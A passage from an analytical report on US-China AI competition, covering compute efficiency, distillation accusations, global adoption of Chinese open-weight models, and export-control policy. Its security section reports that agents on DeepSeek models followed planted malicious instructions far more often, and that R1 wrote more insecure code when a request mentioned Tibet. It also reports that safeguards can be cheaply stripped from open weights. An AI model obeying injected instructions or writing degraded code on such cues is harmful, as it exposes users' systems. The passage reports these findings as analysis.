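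Chinese chipmakers' worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, so this memory saving matters more to them than an equal percentage saving in arithmetic. Efficiency has limits, though, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about ten H200s even at 4 bits each. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that using a form of attention with a fixed-size summary in some layers cuts the cache by up to 75 per cent. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that for K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot trained K3 further instead of building a new base model. This takes relatively little compute, because the company does not have to repeat the largest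 training run.

Alibaba makes both large and small versions of Qwen 3.8. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists one with 2.4 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3. Another has only 27 billion, small enough to run on a single AI chip. The programmer Willison (2026) called the smaller one "truly astonishing" after comparing it with open models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects, open models are likely to spread fastest in repetitive automated work, where a small specialised model is often good enough.

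### Do richer rivals gain as much?

Efficient methods reduce the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability. American companies can use them too, either to reach that level for less money or to train a better model for the same money. With 100,000 H200s, an American company could apply DeepSeek's V4-Pro training methods using ten times the computing power in the same five weeks.

The pace at which methods improve helps show how far efficiency can make up for fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models from many tests on a common scale and estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it used Meta's LLaMA models, which come in several sizes trained in similar ways, to estimate how much ability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. Its central estimates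 had the required compute falling by a factor of four to eight each year. The uncertainty was large, and one estimate of a fourfold fall had a range from one (no improvement) to ten.

Suppose that ability depends only on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. With a fivefold gain each year, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would make up the difference if its methods were ahead by:

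12 months × log(7) ÷ log(5) ≈ 14.5 months

A fourfold to eightfold gain corresponds to 11 to 17 months. To cancel out America's advantage in compute, Chinese companies would have to stay about a year ahead in methods and keep those methods secret. They are not that far ahead, and they do not keep their methods secret. DeepSeek publishes its designs in detail. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), by other researchers, adapted a way of speeding up text generation to V4's compressed attention about three months after the date of DeepSeek's report. American companies that publish less can read Chinese papers without giving away as much of their own work.

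Ideas also reach China from abroad, and export controls on chips do not restrict them. DeepSeek's reports credit Google's earlier work on mixtures of experts, the Muon training algorithm from 2024, and, for the reading shortcut in V4.1, an earlier design called YOCO.

The same formula explains fairly well how Chinese developers stay close behind. If methods improve fivefold a year and a country's compute grows 2.5-fold, which is what a doubling every nine months amounts to, a developer with a seventh of the compute matches its rival's current model after:

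12 months × log(7) ÷ log(5 × 2.5) ≈ 9 months

The measured lag is three to ten months, with most estimates shorter than the formula predicts. This may be because the gap between leading developers is smaller than the gap between national totals, because Chinese companies use their chips better, or because distillation helps them. In any case, the formula predicts that efficiency will quickly bring Chinese companies to today's American level, but that they will remain behind by a steady lag.

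Efficiency gains could even widen the gap if they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most past progress worked this way. It attributes 88 per cent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from older networks to the Transformer, which almost all current language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, those two changes would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of about three.

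A method whose savings double with every tenfold increase in compute would turn a sevenfold compute advantage into an effective advantage of about 12.6 times. This is a serious possibility, but the evidence is about past changes, both of which Chinese developers already have. The 88 per cent figure also depends on extrapolating results from smaller models to the scale of 2023, and the study does not show that compressed attention or mixtures of experts behave in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considered the question but found too little data to test it.

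Recent test results do not show the gap between the best closed and open models growing. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead from the second half of 2025, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. But he also considers closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so part of their advantage may not appear in the tests.

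### Agents bring the shortage back

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an efficient model reduces the computation needed for each answer. But the number of tokens is rising quickly. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis estimated that an agent may go through 20 to 100 rounds on a single task, and at each round the model's input includes everything that came before.

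An agent might take 50 rounds to finish a task, reading 150,000 new tokens and writing 50,000. Its history would grow to 200,000 tokens, and because the model refers back to that history in every round, it would refer back to about five million tokens over the whole task. The cache lets it do this without processing them all again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. At those prices, the task would cost about 7 cents with the cache and 78 cents without it.

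Even with the cache, V4.1-Flash would perform about 4 × 10^15 operations on this task. If ten million people each gave it ten such tasks a day, inference would use as much arithmetic in eleven days as the whole training run. Inference would take even more chip time than this comparison suggests, because a chip generating text is often idle while data arrives from memory.

DeepSeek's pricing is consistent with a shortage of chips. It charges twice as much at busy times, which encourages customers to move their work to hours when its chips would otherwise be idle. Companies with plenty of spare chips have less reason to do this, but peak pricing doesn't prove a shortage, since electricity suppliers and airlines also charge more at peak times in normal conditions.

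Training a model more efficiently can also increase the computing power needed for inference. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash matches the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it gets a larger "thinking budget", meaning it writes more tokens before answering. Those extra tokens use up some of the computing power saved in training each time a customer asks a hard question.

A Chinese company may be able to train a competitive model but not serve it to everyone who wants it. Better methods let each chip serve more customers, but American companies can make similar gains, and they have more chips. Publishing a model's weights partly solves the problem for Chinese developers, because foreign companies can then run it on their own hardware. It does not help customers in China, where chips are scarce for everyone.

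### What a finished task costs

Prices per token say little about what a buyer will pay for a piece of work, since one model may use several times as many tokens as another. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task, which is the cost of running a model through its whole Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares several inexpensive models. The table adds two stronger ones from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*:

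| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | US | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | US | 36 | $0.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | China | 28 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | China | 33 | $0.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | 55 | $2.11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | US | 61 | $6.44 |

Kimi's figures come from an older version of the index than the others, so they allow only a rough comparison with Neon.

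Among low-priced models, the American Muse Ember costs less than a quarter as much per task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and scores three points higher. Their token prices are much closer, with Muse Ember's at $0.10 for new input and $0.50 for output. If DeepSeek kept its September prices for the October version, its model must also have used more tokens per task, because even its peak rates would not explain the whole difference in cost. Muse Ember has weaknesses, chiefly in factual knowledge, where it declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions on one test.

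Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong Chinese model from Moonshot, costs about a third as much per task as Gemini 4 Neon. A comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same version of the index is fairer. Opus scored 58 and costs twice as much as Kimi per token (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 2.8 times as much per task (송, 2026, Wikitree, a Korean news site). Kimi is slower than the average model and generated 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million. Moonshot sells a version two to three times as fast for twice the price.

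Neon isn't cheap, but it costs less than other American models. On a separate index of coding work, it cost $6.86 per task, against $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2, and all three scored about the same. A Chinese company that sets its prices against Anthropic's therefore has to consider Google's prices too.

Whether Kimi K3 is cheaper than a rival can depend on the test and the rival chosen. Cross reported that it cost about a fifth as much as Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that the model cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of office work, and about ten times as much as Moonshot's previous model. It came second only to Fable 5 on that test, but took nearly an hour per task.

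Prices are also an imperfect guide to how many chips a model needs. Meta can afford to sell Muse Ember at a loss to attract customers, and Anthropic may be charging what its customers are willing to pay. The comparison does show that companies outside China also offer low prices. Any price advantage may not last long, because the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months, according to the talk summarised by Conffab.

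### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that some of China's apparent efficiency comes from copying. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of campaigns to copy American models (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories of campaigns against Claude. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

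China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including those in the United States, and that the accusations reflected anxiety and a double standard. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington cited distillation to justify action against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

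The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek is free to use its own models as teachers. But Anthropic and OpenAI object to rivals using theirs without permission, in breach of terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. Both companies also have a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors, so their accusations need evidence that outsiders can check.

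Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers doubted the claim about Kimi K3 for lack of such evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot also could have used Fable 5's answers only briefly, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes longer than that, so those answers could have influenced only the last stages. Those stages matter a great deal for agents, however, and Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models before then.

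Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. The outputs of Claude or GPT could teach a student model how to solve problems, but they would not show its developers how to shrink a cache or balance the load between experts. Distillation therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's savings in memory and arithmetic, but the company's published designs do.

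If distillation does matter a lot, it weakens the chip controls in a way that BIS cannot fix by counting chips. The student model's developer benefits from the computing power that an American company used to train the teacher, and needs only an account to do so. American companies can block suspicious accounts, but they risk losing honest customers who also send many questions. They can also keep their best models private for longer, which would delay copying but reduce their revenue. Both measures would slow the developers of student models more than the developers of teacher models, because distillation depends on somebody else having trained the better model first.

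## Are buyers outside the two countries choosing Chinese AI?

Developers in many countries have taken up Chinese AI models, but very few buyers outside China have chosen Chinese AI chips. Developers can use the models without the chips because open-weight models run on any suitable hardware. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. G42 had already dropped its Chinese hardware suppliers to get American chips, but evidently saw no conflict in using a Chinese model.

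### What the download figures count

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, an American website. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

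These figures count any request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model to its own servers and uses it for years may add only one. This inflates the counts for small models, which suit automated tests because they are cheap to run. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and Alibaba publishes many of them. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, the most downloaded by May 2026 was an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next model.

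Derived models are better evidence of real work because someone had to adapt the original, for instance by training it further on legal documents or another language. In February 2026 developers based 70 per cent of new derived models on Chinese models, up from 10 per cent in November 2023.

Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Fortune (2026) compared Qwen's downloads with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Alibaba's total includes downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, while the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). On Hugging Face, Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, about five times Google's total. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives as 151,448,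 about half the number Alibaba claimed.

Chinese models have a smaller lead in some other counts. China has 44 per cent of downloads and the United States 28 per cent in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which uses data on popular new models from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025). All these studies sort models by where the developer is based, so they cannot show how many users are outside China and the United States.

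### Who uses the models

People who open a chatbot in a web browser mostly choose an American one. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. American services received about 93 per cent of the 8.2 billion visits in August 2025, although visits to Chinese services had earlier risen by 460 per cent in two months. Web traffic does not include the use of models that an organisation has downloaded, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out. It also leaves out use through phone apps and business software, a gap that the World Bank acknowledges in similar data.

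Use of Chinese AI varies a great deal by country. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus as DeepSeek's strongest markets. Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba, according to an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026). DeepSeek's use in sub-Saharan Africa was two to four times the global level. Underreported China's *China's DeepSeek* gives shares of 18 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 per cent for Zimbabwe, though other press accounts of the same data have lower figures. Microsoft sells competing services and has an interest in how Washington sees this contest, but one would expect DeepSeek to do well where American services are hard to get, and Microsoft's country pattern fits that.

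Scientific papers are one of the few sources that show which models professionals outside China choose. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for models that the researchers had used themselves. Among papers that relied on a single family of models and had no visible link to China, the estimated share using a Chinese open-weight model rose from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 37.1 per cent at Chinese institutions. Researchers with no visible link to China were still twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model, at 18.5 per cent. The 9.2 per cent figure includes American researchers, and it is uncertain because many of the papers that used Qwen lacked data on the authors' countries.

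Developers who buy access to models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers, use Chinese models more than American ones. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of its top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore processed at least 53 per cent of the total.

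OpenRouter's figures leave out what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, and price-conscious developers have more reason than most to use a service that makes switching between models easy. Some press accounts ignore these limits. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, for example, reported a share of OpenRouter's 2025 traffic as a share of worldwide usage.

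Counting tokens also exaggerates the commercial value of cheap models. DeepSeek's latest V4.1-Flash led the table with 65 trillion tokens that week. If the traffic resembled the agent task described earlier, which used about 5.2 million tokens and cost 7 cents at off-peak prices, it would have brought in:

65 trillion ÷ 5.2 million × $0.07 ≈ $0.9 million

Less than a million dollars a week is very little for the platform's most popular model. Yicai Global notes that Chinese companies struggle to make money from this lead because customers still often pay foreign rivals for high-value work.

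A few publicly backed projects have also built on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 released one based on Qwen3, which Alibaba had trained on 119 languages and dialects. Projects can reverse such choices, as MBZUAI did when it replaced Qwen with its own base model for the second version of K2 Think.

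### American companies use them too

Chinese models have also spread in the United States, where companies can buy any American model on the market. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the House's China committee. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

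Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, also without paying a Chinese developer. Chinese developers' revenue is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use their models.

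DoorDash's answers also suggest how dependent users become on these models. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere built its main product, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the model. Until then, Anysphere's customers could not have taken its origin into account.

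The chairmen presented the three companies as illustrations and, in the parts that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed, did not accuse them of breaking any law. Investigators picked the companies because they use Chinese models, so these examples cannot show how common the practice is. The News repeats a popular estimate that about 80 per cent of American AI startups use Chinese open models. According to Memorandum, the figure comes from Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about startups that had already chosen open-weight models.

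### Chinese clouds abroad

Alibaba and Huawei sell cloud services well beyond China. By late 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 29 regions worldwide, each a group of data centres serving one area, and had announced its first sites in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023 and another in Cairo in 2024. A region may offer mostly ordinary computing and storage, so the number of regions does not show how much AI business either company does abroad.

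US rules make it hard for Chinese companies to fill their data centres abroad with AI chips. Alibaba needs a licence to put advanced American chips in a data centre in Dubai, and the November 2026 rule limits how many of these chips it can rent from a local partner. Chinese-made chips are also scarce.

American cloud companies have far more chips than Chinese ones and are willing to run Chinese models. Amazon began offering DeepSeek and Qwen through Bedrock, its AI service, in 2025. Export controls may therefore be steering foreign users of Chinese models towards American clouds. Those users pay an American company for computing, while Alibaba, which makes Qwen, gains popularity among developers but little revenue.

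### Huawei's offers of chips

In the summer of 2025 Huawei tried to sell small numbers of its Ascend chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia. It offered the older 910B in quantities in the low thousands, according to CIOTech Outlook's *Huawei targets AI chip deals in emerging ME & SEA markets now* (2025). For its better 910C chips, it offered remote access to a CloudMatrix system in China and did not propose to export the machines. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* and TrendForce reported the response:

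| Country | Reported state of talks in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No interest from MBZUAI and others |
| Saudi Arabia | More receptive, possibly through the state data and AI authority, but no deal |
| Thailand | Unclear |
| Malaysia | A possible deal for about 3,000 chips, status unclear |

Huawei does not publish its foreign sales of Ascend chips, so it may have made small sales since. None of these offers came close to the roughly 320,000 chips that an AI data centre on the scale of Stargate UAE would need.

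Malaysia came closest to a public commitment. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day or so. Huawei then told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

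The reports do not establish why Teo's office retracted the announcement. American pressure is a likely reason, given the timing and how much American trade and investment Malaysia could lose. Huawei's limited production is a less likely reason, because 3,000 chips would have been under 0.4 per cent of the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025.

### Why buyers chose Chinese models

Buyers most often say they choose Chinese AI for its price. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, instead cited performance as the reason for moving his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek's free chatbot removed a financial barrier that keeps people in poorer countries from using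 advanced AI.

Meta's Muse Ember costs less per task than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so buyers do not need a Chinese model to get a low price. But Muse Ember is closed, so a company cannot retrain it at will or run it on its own servers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists control, privacy and the ability to modify a model among the reasons people choose open ones. In a letter to DoorDash, the House chairmen recognised that American companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

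For buyers who want an open model, the lack of a strong American one matters a lot. The chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance buyers wanted. Meta's Llama fell from 37 per cent of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 to nothing by that August, after a disappointing new version. Download data suggest that buyers would use a strong American model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became one of the most successful models of its size, with 20 times as many downloads six months after release as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for that class.

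There is less evidence about language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes faster adoption of AI in Asia, especially in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly to better performance in Asian languages. That finding concerns AI in general, so it does not show that language led people to Chinese models. Sea-Lion is a clearer case, because AI Singapore needed a base model that already handled many languages.

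Some users use whichever chatbot comes on their phone. Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek use were often high where Huawei and other Chinese companies sell phones with it as the default chatbot. Huawei also promotes DeepSeek in Africa. American chip policy does little to change this distribution advantage.

Finally, the Chinese government wants Chinese models to spread. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and state funds help developers withstand heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how more users can lead to more improvements, which attract more users. But Stanford HAI, a university research institute, is unsure whether Chinese companies can turn their models' popularity into a lasting business.

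### Did American delays send buyers to China?

There is no public case of a buyer giving up on American AI chips because of a delay or refusal and installing a comparable number of Chinese ones. The long wait in the Gulf in 2025 was a good test. Huawei made its offers while American officials still disagreed about the terms for sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). G42 and Humain kept waiting, and in November they got permission to buy Nvidia's chips.

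Gulf buyers might not wait indefinitely. They were comparing a promise of tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips with a few thousand older Huawei Ascend chips, and they might decide differently if Huawei made a larger offer.

Malaysian data centres were buying Nvidia chips in large numbers when Teo spoke, and Washington had just abandoned the rule that would have capped those purchases. The planned Huawei chips would have added to that supply, so Malaysia, too, was not turning to China because the United States had refused to sell it chips. American opposition probably helped to stop the plan.

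American refusal to supply has helped Chinese companies more clearly in chatbots. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, Belarus, Iran or Cuba, which are among DeepSeek's strongest markets, and DeepSeek gained users there whom American companies had turned away. But sanctions and the companies' own policies kept American chatbots out of those countries, so these cases have little bearing on the effects of slow export licences for chips. DeepSeek also has a substantial share in Kenya and South Africa, where people can use American services. Price and Chinese phones are more plausible explanations there than American refusal.

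### Security, censorship and bias

The risk to a user's data depends mainly on who runs the model. DeepSeek's website and app send what users type to the company. According to CyberScoop, the House China committee concluded in 2025 that the website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" on Americans. Australia, Germany and the United States have restricted DeepSeek, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers does not send that data to DeepSeek. Moolenaar and Garbarino agree that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

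A downloaded model keeps the behaviour it acquired in training. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their tasks. This is a practical danger for a company that uses an agent to read email, since anyone can email it such instructions. However, the US government, which ran the tests, wants American models to win, and DeepSeek has since replaced the tested models several times.

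Political training can also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs, adding irrelevant details to some of the requests. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases without added details, and in 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political limits, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. A standard coding test would have missed the difference because such tests do not mention Tibet. The result supports the chairmen's warning that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave.

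Buyers do not seem to mind Chinese models' censorship much, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues. Many uses, such as rebooking a holiday flat, rarely involve censored topics like the Tiananmen Square massacre. Censorship matters more when a model answers schoolchildren's questions or summarises the news, and a government that puts Qwen or DeepSeek into such services should test for it. Developers can retrain an open model to answer questions its makers wanted it to avoid, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but they can correct only the faults they know about.

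The House investigation also raises concerns that have little to do with who buys the models. Chinese military tenders in 2026 called for DeepSeek and other model families, some of which American companies also use. The tenders show that the People's Liberation Army finds the models useful, but they do not make Airbnb's copy of Qwen more dangerous.

Misuse by criminals is a more serious worry. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

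Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were hacked over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An equally capable American open-weight model would create the same danger, so Washington's aim of competing with Chinese open models conflicts with its aim of keeping such abilities from criminals. Refusing to use Chinese AI would not have protected the banks, because the attacker could still download it.

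Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the US government to support American open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help buyers everywhere, including those who are willing to use a Chinese model but want to know when they are using one.

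## What makes a supplier of AI reliable?

A company that builds a service on AI needs chips and models for years, so it has to judge how a supplier will behave after the first delivery. A reliable supplier delivers on time and keeps providing repairs, updates and new versions. The rules on what it may sell stay the same long enough for customers to plan. Neither the supplier nor its government threatens to stop deliveries to win concessions.

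Few suppliers are reliable in every respect. American AI chips often arrive late because BIS is short of staff, which is a nuisance to the buyer but not a threat. A supplier that delivers on time can be more dangerous if its government waits until the buyer depends on that supplier and then makes demands.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre whose cooling, networks and software suit one supplier's chips. With another supplier's chips, the centre would be worth only $600 million. The company could have rejected an unfair offer at no cost before building, but rejecting one now would cost it $400 million, so the supplier can demand almost that much in higher prices or new conditions. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set it out in a 1978 article on why companies sometimes buy their suppliers instead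 of signing contracts with them.

The problem also hurts suppliers, because a buyer who expects a supplier to exploit its dependence will build less or go elsewhere. Many suppliers therefore limit their own power in advance, usually by signing a long contract with penalties for breach. Nvidia can sign such a contract with a Gulf company, but it cannot promise that BIS will grant the export licences, and BIS can revoke a licence without notice.

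G42's position has some features of a hold-up. After G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring, BIS gave it licence-free access to chips. That access ends in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 becomes a US company. G42 could have refused such terms more easily while it still had Chinese suppliers. However, BIS may have good security reasons for the deadline, and G42 did get easier access to chips.

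A buyer can also make a cut-off expensive for the supplier's country. American companies will run two-thirds of the chips in the Qatari deal, so Washington would damage their business too if it stopped supplies to Qatar. The UAE's investments in the United States have the opposite effect, because Washington could freeze them in a dispute.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study this kind of power between states in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, European and American pressure led SWIFT, the main messaging service for international payments, to disconnect Iranian banks. The United States has both powers over AI chips. BIS can refuse a licence, and it requires customer checks and monitoring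 that help American officials see who is using the chips.

The main objection is that cutting off supply weakens later threats to do so, because customers who have seen one cut-off prepare for the next. How quickly they can switch suppliers depends on whether anyone else sells something comparable.

### Washington's changes of course

Since January 2025 the US government has changed course on AI chips and related exports at least seven times:

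- It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.
- It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again.
- It lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to license rare earth magnets.
- It extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, then suspended the extension.
- It opened sales of the H200 to China.
- It drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule and withdrew it a month later.
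- It restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies, which it had allowed since 2009.

That is about one change every three months. Most of them made American products easier to buy, but a buyer planning a data centre has to assume that the rules can also tighten without warning. Most of the changes also concerned China. Buyers elsewhere had more to fear from the Diffusion Rule and from the November 2026 rule, which imposed new licence requirements on five countries on the day BIS published it.

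Keeping export rules stable can make them less effective. Rhodium Group credited BIS with unusual agility for rewriting its first chip thresholds within a year. By then Nvidia had designed chips that fell just within the old limits, and China could have kept buying them if BIS had left the rule unchanged for the sake of customers. But this argument cannot justify every change. Nobody was evading the H20 rules when Washington stopped the sales and restarted them a few months later.

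### China's rare earth controls

China's strongest lever is its supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. The Institute of Geoeconomics paper *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* describes advanced chips as a chokepoint for China and rare earths as one for the United States.

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its lists, and ten days later China's commerce ministry announced new export controls (Cui, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*). The Chinese controls copied several American methods. They covered some goods made outside China, included a 50 per cent ownership rule and set a presumption that licences for foreign military users would be denied, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule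 for export controls*. Each exporter would also have had to warn customers by letter that products made with the controlled material needed a Chinese licence, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

The main provisions of China's export controls were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. Beijing suspended them in November, after the same talks that led Washington to suspend its rule on subsidiaries. The controls were retaliation, but they were not limited to American buyers, so a German manufacturer with no part in the dispute would also have needed Chinese licences.

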